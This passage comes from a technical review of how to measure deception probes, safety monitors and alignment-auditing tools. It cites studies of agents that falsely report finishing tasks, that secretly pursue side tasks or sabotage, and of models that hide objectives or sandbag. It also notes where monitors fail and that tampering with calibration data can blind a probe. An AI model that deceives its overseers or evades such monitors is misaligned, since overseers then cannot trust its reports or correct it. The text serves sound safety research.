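where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An area of 0.95 would then mean catching 50% at a 1% false-positive rate. Real probes can be far from this prediction in either direction.

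| Test | ROC AUC | Predicted catch rate at 1% | Actual catch rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.963 | 58% | 87% |
| False reports by Gemini agents | 0.979 | 71% | 19% |
| Any deception by Gemini agents | 0.943 | 46% | 18% |

The last two rows come from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents under pressure and checks their reports against what they did. In one case, an agent used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The probe for such false reports caught 7 of 37 runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. An auditor who can tolerate 5% might therefore consider the probe excellent, even though it would miss 30 of the 37 runs at 1%. *AgentDecept* counts false positives per harmless turn but detections per run, so these points don't lie on the ROC curve whose area is 0.979.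 An honest run with many turns would raise false alarms more often than the stated rates suggest.

Gao reports a more extreme example, a monitor that predicts whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instructions. Its area under the curve was 0.922 when scored run by run, but with the threshold set to limit false positives to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases that included a successful attack.

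A small difference in area under the ROC curve can also go with a large difference in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement the model should have known to be false. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for one prefilled answer from its score for the other. For comparison, the language model Kimi K3 read the same transcripts with the agent's reasoning removed.

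On one set of tasks, the best probe had an area under the curve of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. But at a 1% false-positive rate, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the monitor Kimi K3 did. The best probe led at 1% for each of the three largest agents, but probes led by area for only two of them, so the ranking for the third depends on the measure used.

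Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives. They did this for both probes and text monitors, so the comparison between them is reasonable, but the results give no evidence that the thresholds would work on other tasks. They warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

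A probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can rise even when the probe ranks prompts as well as before. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate is then 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update to the model raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The ROC AUC doesn't change, because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

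Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that detect harmful prompts. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 tests covering 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled ten times and at least halved once. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the curve never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the area would have missed these shifts.

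Shire and Kim fixed this by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without any new labels. The fix depends on nobody tampering with the stored prompts. In a set of 1,000, a 1% threshold depends on about ten of the highest scores. When they replaced 1% of such a set with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

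Text-based detectors can have the same problem. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates probabilities for answers to questions about a transcript. They used 44 benchmarks for deception, sycophancy and other misbehaviour. Jev's median ROC AUC was 0.905, but its average probability differed from the actual share of bad cases by a median of 12.5 percentage points. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, its median F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, was 0.706. Refitting the threshold for each benchmark raised the median to 0.822, or to 0.793 when they used only ten labelled cases.

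The case for refitting is weaker than those medians suggest. Almost all of the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On the validated ones, refitting lowered the median F1 slightly, from 0.721 to 0.694. The share of bad cases in a benchmark also depends on how its makers built it, and Jev can't determine that share from one transcript.

### When the ranking fails

A probe can do poorly on new data because its threshold is wrong or because it scores honest responses above deceptive ones. Changing the threshold can't fix the second problem. To tell which problem it is, a researcher can calculate the ROC AUC on the new data alone. If the AUC is still high, choosing a new threshold on harmless cases may be enough, but if it has fallen, the probe itself needs changing.

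Deception probes often fail to rank lies above honest answers on Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' collection of several kinds of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested probes on four parts of it with the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. When the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it was human, a logistic-regression probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 at the deeper of two layers. When the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the area was 0.13, which means the probe usually scored honest answers above lies. Reversing the scores would give 0.87, but knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples from the new setting.

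The study also gives catch rates at a default threshold of 0.5, which are misleading without the false-positive rate. One simple probe caught 90% of the lies about the model itself, but the area under its ROC curve was only 0.44. Because an ROC curve never falls, the area under it is at least TPR × (1 − FPR), so the probe's false-positive rate at that threshold must have been at least 1 − 0.44/0.90, or 51%.

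The activations do contain the information needed to detect the lies about hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on half of the examples and tested on the other half had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.95. The difficulty is in training a probe on one kind of lie so that it also detects another.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in area, while the choice of layer explained 3%. The standard wording gave an area of 0.984 on one Liars' Bench dataset but 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. Wording that described dishonesty under pressure raised the area on that set to 0.697. This gain is probably overstated, because they tried many wordings and reported the best one for each dataset.

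Probes may also learn something that merely accompanies lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests that separate lying from what usually accompanies it. In one, the model is told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks obedience will rate the wrong answer as more honest. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests. Many also failed to flag falsehoods when the model played a character such as a flat-earther, but it is less clear that probes should flag these, since many users ask for role-play and nobody is deceived.

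Training on more kinds of lies may not be enough either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models themselves, rather than probes, to say whether they had lied. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. By the bell-curve formula, the models would catch 50% of lies of the trained kinds at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 6% to 9% of other lies.

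As contrary evidence, *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on one format of deceptive prompt had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.873 on another format within the same model family. It acknowledges that part of this transfer comes from the structure of the prompts. An area of 0.873 also corresponds to catching only about 24% of deceptive examples at a 1% false-positive rate, if the scores for deceptive and honest examples are normally distributed with equal variance.

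When a test mixes easy and hard lies, a high catch rate can hide a detector's failure to separate the hard ones from truthful responses. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated lies the model told on instruction from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished spontaneous lies. For the larger model, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, so a detector that caught every instructed lie and no spontaneous one would catch 96% overall, even though an auditor most needs to find the spontaneous lies.

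Wrong labels lower the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate much more than they lower the area under the curve. Suppose a detector separates lies from honest responses perfectly, but 3% of the responses labelled honest are really lies that look like the others. The area is still 0.985. To keep the measured false-positive rate at 1%, however, the threshold has to rise until the detector flags only a third of the mislabelled lies, and it then catches only a third of the correctly labelled ones too. This is a realistic worry, because about a quarter of the labels changed when Hopkins and colleagues had another model check them. A low catch rate at 1% is therefore a reason to read the highest-scoring responses labelled honest before concluding that the probe is at fault.

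### Probes in production

Google DeepMind's research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks informed the probes it now runs on Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of errors, rather than fixing a false-positive rate. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. As with net benefit, researchers must state how much each error matters. At the resulting threshold, the selected probe had very different false-positive rates on different sets of harmless prompts.

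| Harmless prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% |
| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% |
| Longer conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% |

The overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of prompts in harmless traffic. If 2% were short security questions and the rest were ordinary short prompts, the overall rate would be 0.8%, but the probe would still flag one security question in fifteen. A limit on the overall rate would therefore not protect the people who ask those questions.

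Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using only short prompts, and for some probe designs these thresholds failed badly on long prompts. One probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of very long harmless prompts. It caught every long attack, but that is of little use at such a high false-positive rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's production system, in which a linear probe is the first stage and a second stage combines the probe with another classifier. The paper measures the share of real traffic that the whole system, rather than the probe alone, refused in its first week. That share includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share refused by mistake. A false alarm from the first stage may lead only to a second check, so that stage can run at a higher false-positive rate than a probe that blocks users by itself.

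### How many cases a fixed point needs

An evaluator needs many harmless cases to measure a false-positive rate near 1%. Ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 false alarms in 10,000, it runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. An evaluator who sees no false alarms in 300 cases can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1%, because a detector with a true rate of 1% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

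Gao's formula requires 59 harmless cases to certify a 5% limit on the false-positive rate with 95% confidence, and 299 to certify a 1% limit. With exactly 299, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, which may be so high that the probe catches very little. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 1,000, it can be the fifth-highest score, so that only four harmless cases exceed it. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no false alarms because it raised no alarms at all.

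These intervals assume that the harmless cases resemble those the probe will meet later. A significance test can help show when they don't. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold for a 10% false-positive limit, but one monitor then flagged 14 of 75 new harmless cases. If both groups had come from the same source, the chance of 14 or more flags would have been about 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

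The catch rate is also uncertain, and examples of real deception are often scarce. The 7 catches out of 37 in *AgentDecept* give a 95% interval of about 9% to 34%, and the 21 catches at a 2% false-positive rate give 41% to 71%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way takes nearly 400 deceptive cases when the catch rate is near 50%.

Cases also need to be independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports that its probe caught 82% of the calls in which an agent leaked information, with an interval of 67% to 91%. That width implies about 40 leaking calls. If several came from the same episode, the true uncertainty is larger. Counting episodes instead of calls also changes the result. In development, a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless calls caught most leaking calls, but one that flagged about 5% of harmless episodes caught only about a third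 of leaking episodes before the first leak.

### Comparing two probes on the same cases

Two probes tested on the same cases will often catch the same obvious lies and miss the same subtle ones. A paired test compares the probes using only the cases where they disagree. For example, if an evaluator sets both probes to a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless conversations and tries them on 100 lies, the comparison uses only the lies that one probe catches and the other misses.

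| | Probe 2 catches | Probe 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 catches | 57 | 13 |
| Probe 1 misses | 3 | 27 |

Out of the same 100 lies, probe 1 catches 70 and probe 2 catches 60. They disagree on 16 lies, and probe 1 is right on 13 of them. By McNemar's test, if the probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, as often as 16 coin tosses give 13 or more of either side. If the evaluator instead treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 100, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so there might be no difference. An evaluator can't run McNemar's test from the two catch rates alone, because with the same totals but 25 lies caught only by probe 1 and 15 only by probe 2, the chance would be about 15%.

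The test treats the thresholds as fixed. To include the uncertainty in setting them, the evaluator can repeatedly draw random samples of the harmless and deceptive cases, reset both thresholds on each sample, and record the difference in catch rates. Both probes must use the same sample each time, or the comparison loses the advantage of pairing.

Two detectors set to the same false-positive limit can have different false-positive rates on new cases, so the evaluator should report their actual rates. Gao compared a text-based monitor with an activation monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, both set to a 5% limit. The text-based monitor caught 61% at an actual false-positive rate of 4.7%, and the activation monitor caught 72% at 1.8%. The mismatch doesn't matter here because the activation monitor caught more at a lower false-positive rate. If the text-based monitor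 had caught more, its higher false-positive rate could have been the reason, and the comparison would have needed new thresholds.

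## What should be held equal when auditing tools are compared?

A fair comparison of auditing tools uses the same investigator, target models and total budget for each tool, and includes audits without the tool. Published comparisons usually leave at least one of these unequal, most often the budget, because a tool can do a lot of work that nobody counts toward the budget.

In such an audit, an investigator (a person or an AI agent) looks for a flaw in a model without knowing what it is, or sometimes whether there is one. The investigator can talk to the model and can also use interpretability tools, which produce far more evidence than the investigator can read, such as lists of active SAE features or plain-English descriptions of the model's activations.

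### Success within a budget

Let T be the amount of budget the investigator has used when she first identifies the flaw correctly. Success within a budget b is then

S(b) = P(T ≤ b),

the share of audits that succeed before the budget runs out. For a tool that ranks items for her to inspect, precision at K is the share of the first K items that are relevant. Neither measure depends on how the tool ranks items that she never reaches.

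Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, 20 of which relate to the flaw, and the auditor has time to read 50. Tool C ranks eight relevant features in its top 50 and spreads the other 12 evenly over the rest of the list. Tool D ranks only one in its top 50 and spreads the other 19 evenly over places 51 to 1,000.

| | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC over all features | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Relevant features in the first 50 | 8 | 1 |
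| Precision at 50 | 16% | 2% |
| Relevant features in the first 200 (expected) | 8.2 | 4 |
| Relevant features in the first 1,000 (expected) | 9.1 | 20 |

D has the better overall ranking because all its relevant features are in the top tenth of the list, but the auditor will read only the top 0.5%. D finds more relevant features than C only if she can read more than about 420 features. Because the number she reads is fixed, she needs no exchange rate, as in Flores and colleagues' quota-limited decisions.

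How much C's lead matters depends on her skill. If each relevant feature gives her an independent 20% chance of recognising the flaw, she succeeds 83% of the time with C and 20% with D. If she can recognise the flaw from any one relevant feature, she succeeds with either tool.

### An early controlled study

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal flaws that users don't know to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned a random subset of the participants about possible irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

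| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed model conclusively, although its median rating fell from 4 to 3. Seeing influential training images lowered people's ratings of the sound model by the same amount, so the images may only have made people more suspicious in general. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model.

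The study's random assignment and control group are strengths, but it could not match how much there was to read, because a heat map, a chart of concepts and a set of training images are different kinds of object. A further test, on X-rays of children's hands, shows why the comparison has to include false alarms. When the classifier relied on the tag, the method Guided Backprop produced the maps most similar to the correct explanation (0.81, against 0.65 to 0.67 for three others). Guided Backprop's maps were still the most similar to that explanation (0.61, against 0.46 to 0.56) when the classifier ignored the tag, which made the explanation wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may detect unknown signals after all.

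### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic asked four human teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing tools, reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

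All four teams had the same target, but their members differed in skill, and nobody could play again after learning the answer. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. The game showed that people can find such an objective, but four results are too few to rank the tools they used.

AI agents can play the same game many times from the same starting point. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It won 13% of the time, and the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, but this setup also used more attempts. If attempts were independent, four would include at least one success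 43% of the time, so the extra attempts alone may explain the improvement. Bricken and colleagues also developed the agent on the game they tested it on, which may have raised its scores despite their precautions.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version of the model and gave a small example of inspection with a fixed K. They ranked SAE features by total activity on a set of prompts and examined the top 20. One was active when the model exploited a bias, for instance by quoting a country's population in brackets for no reason. If the other 19 were irrelevant, precision at 20 was 5%. The researchers already knew the hidden objective, and the feature also responded to chemistry terms, so an investigator who didn't know the objective might have passed over it. They were unsure whether the feature would have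 helped an auditing team.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it has learned not to admit, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It makes 16 attempts with each tool on each model, each limited to 25,000 tokens and ten guesses. The baseline is a default agent that can only chat with the target.

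The most successful tools were scaffolded black-box tools, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the target's responses. Interpretability tools helped in some cases. For one group of models, the default agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with SAE features and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

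The token limit doesn't include what the tools return. One call to a scaffolded tool can collect 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, for a total of up to 12,800 tokens, about half the agent's allowance. The limit also excludes the interpretability tools' advance analysis of 50 prompts. The ranking is therefore useful to someone who mainly needs to limit the agent's own tokens, but it might be different if queries to the target were the scarce resource. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) counts reading an interpretability tool's output as two of the agent's turns in its audits of medical models with planted biases.

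The choice of target models also affects the results. Averaged over tools, the agent in *AuditBench* succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from synthetic documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned theirs from example conversations and had been trained more strongly to conceal them. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than the default agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

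Some planted flaws may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model. Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues studied 19 models that other researchers had given harmless quirks by different training methods, and found that the logit lens, which reads the words a model's internal activations favour, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Testing different tools on different targets could therefore make a tool look weak when the problem is damage to the model.

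### The tool or the investigator with the tool

These experiments measure how well a particular investigator does with a particular tool. Subtracting the same investigator's success without the tool gives the tool's contribution, but only for that investigator.

*AuditBench* found that tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. When it had summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, it questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent and missed behaviours that the default agent normally found. For a model that hardcodes answers to coding tests, SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

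How well a tool is implemented can matter even more. Honesty steering changes a model's activations to push it towards honest answers. On two groups of AuditBench models, the benchmark's own version succeeded about 35% to 39% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% for an investigator without steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) changed how the steering works and the examples used to find the honesty direction, and reports success rates of about 83% to 91%. Anyone who judged honesty steering by the original version would have dropped it. Researchers who compare their own tool with an older one should therefore put similar effort into tuning both.

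Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI predictor a conversation and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a tool that describes activations in words, but none of these improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, with different numbers of calls, and after an AI agent had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings, so a weak predictor or poor tuning is a less likely explanation. The tools could still be useful in the auditing games, which hide a planted flaw, because this test used behaviours that arose naturally and the predictor could already see the conversation.

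An experiment at Anthropic varied the investigator instead. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, average scores and a summary report. The agent alone exposed one saboteur. A human researcher with the same material and a two-hour limit classified all five models correctly.

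Two hours allows less than four seconds per transcript, so he read the ones with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The other two saboteurs' average scores were no higher than the benign models', because all five models often behaved erratically, which hid the sabotage. But some of the top-scoring transcripts contained obvious sabotage. As with tools C and D, the result depended on the top of the list.

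### What a clean audit proves

Suppose one model in ten has a flaw of the kind an audit looks for, and the audit flags 60% of flawed models and clears 95% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it clears 40 of the 100 flawed ones and 855 of the 900 sound ones. A cleared model therefore has a 40 in 895 chance of being flawed, or about 4.5%. With π for the share of models that are flawed,

P(flaw | clean audit) = π(1 − TPR) / [π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)].

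The clean result cuts the probability that the model is flawed from 10% to about 4.5%. The probability would fall only slightly further, to 4.3%, if the tool never flagged a sound model, but it would fall to 1.2% if the tool instead caught 90% of flawed models. A second clean audit would lower it from 4.5% to 1.9% if the two audits' mistakes were independent. Repeating the audit with the same tool would probably miss the same flaws and so add very little.

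This calculation needs the two rates at the point where the auditor flags a model, and an AUC doesn't supply them. Both audits below have an ROC curve with a single corner and an area of 0.775.

| | Audit 1 | Audit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged | 60% | 95% |
| Sound models cleared | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean result | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Chance of a flaw after a flag | 57% | 21% |

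Reliable rates are hard to obtain. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often an investigator would accuse a sound model. Treutlein and colleagues included sound models, but catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 29%. At that rate, and with 95% of sound models cleared, a model that passed the audit would still have a 7.6% chance of being flawed. Their saboteurs also did not try to hide, so the catch rate could be much lower for a model that conceals its aims.

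A clean audit result can be wrong. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a team looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two of the five models did this, and the other three were benign, some with odd habits meant to cause false alarms. After up to 160 person-hours, the team flagged all three benign models and one of the underperforming ones, and cleared the other underperforming model.

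### Auditors with different budgets

One objection to matching budgets is that future auditors will have different budgets. An auditor who reads 50 features today may soon have AI agents that can read 1,000. She would choose tool C based on a comparison at 50 features, but tool D finds about twice as many relevant features at 1,000.

The second phase of the same game also shows how much a result can depend on the limits set on the team. Taylor and colleagues gave the team up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. The team then classified two of the five models correctly, up from one. Time and access changed together, so it is unclear which helped. The team ran out of time before it could try its best method on every model and test. Later analysis by people who knew the answers suggested that doing so would probably have corrected two more classifications.

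The objection is a good reason to report success at several budgets, such as 50, 200 and 1,000 features, so that auditors can look up the one closest to their own. It is a weaker reason to average the results, because the average would again depend on how the budgets are weighted. If researchers record when an investigator first names the flaw, one long audit also gives results for every shorter budget. These may understate what a shorter audit could achieve, since an investigator who knows she has only an hour will probably start with the most promising evidence. Separate audits at each budget avoid this problem but take more work.
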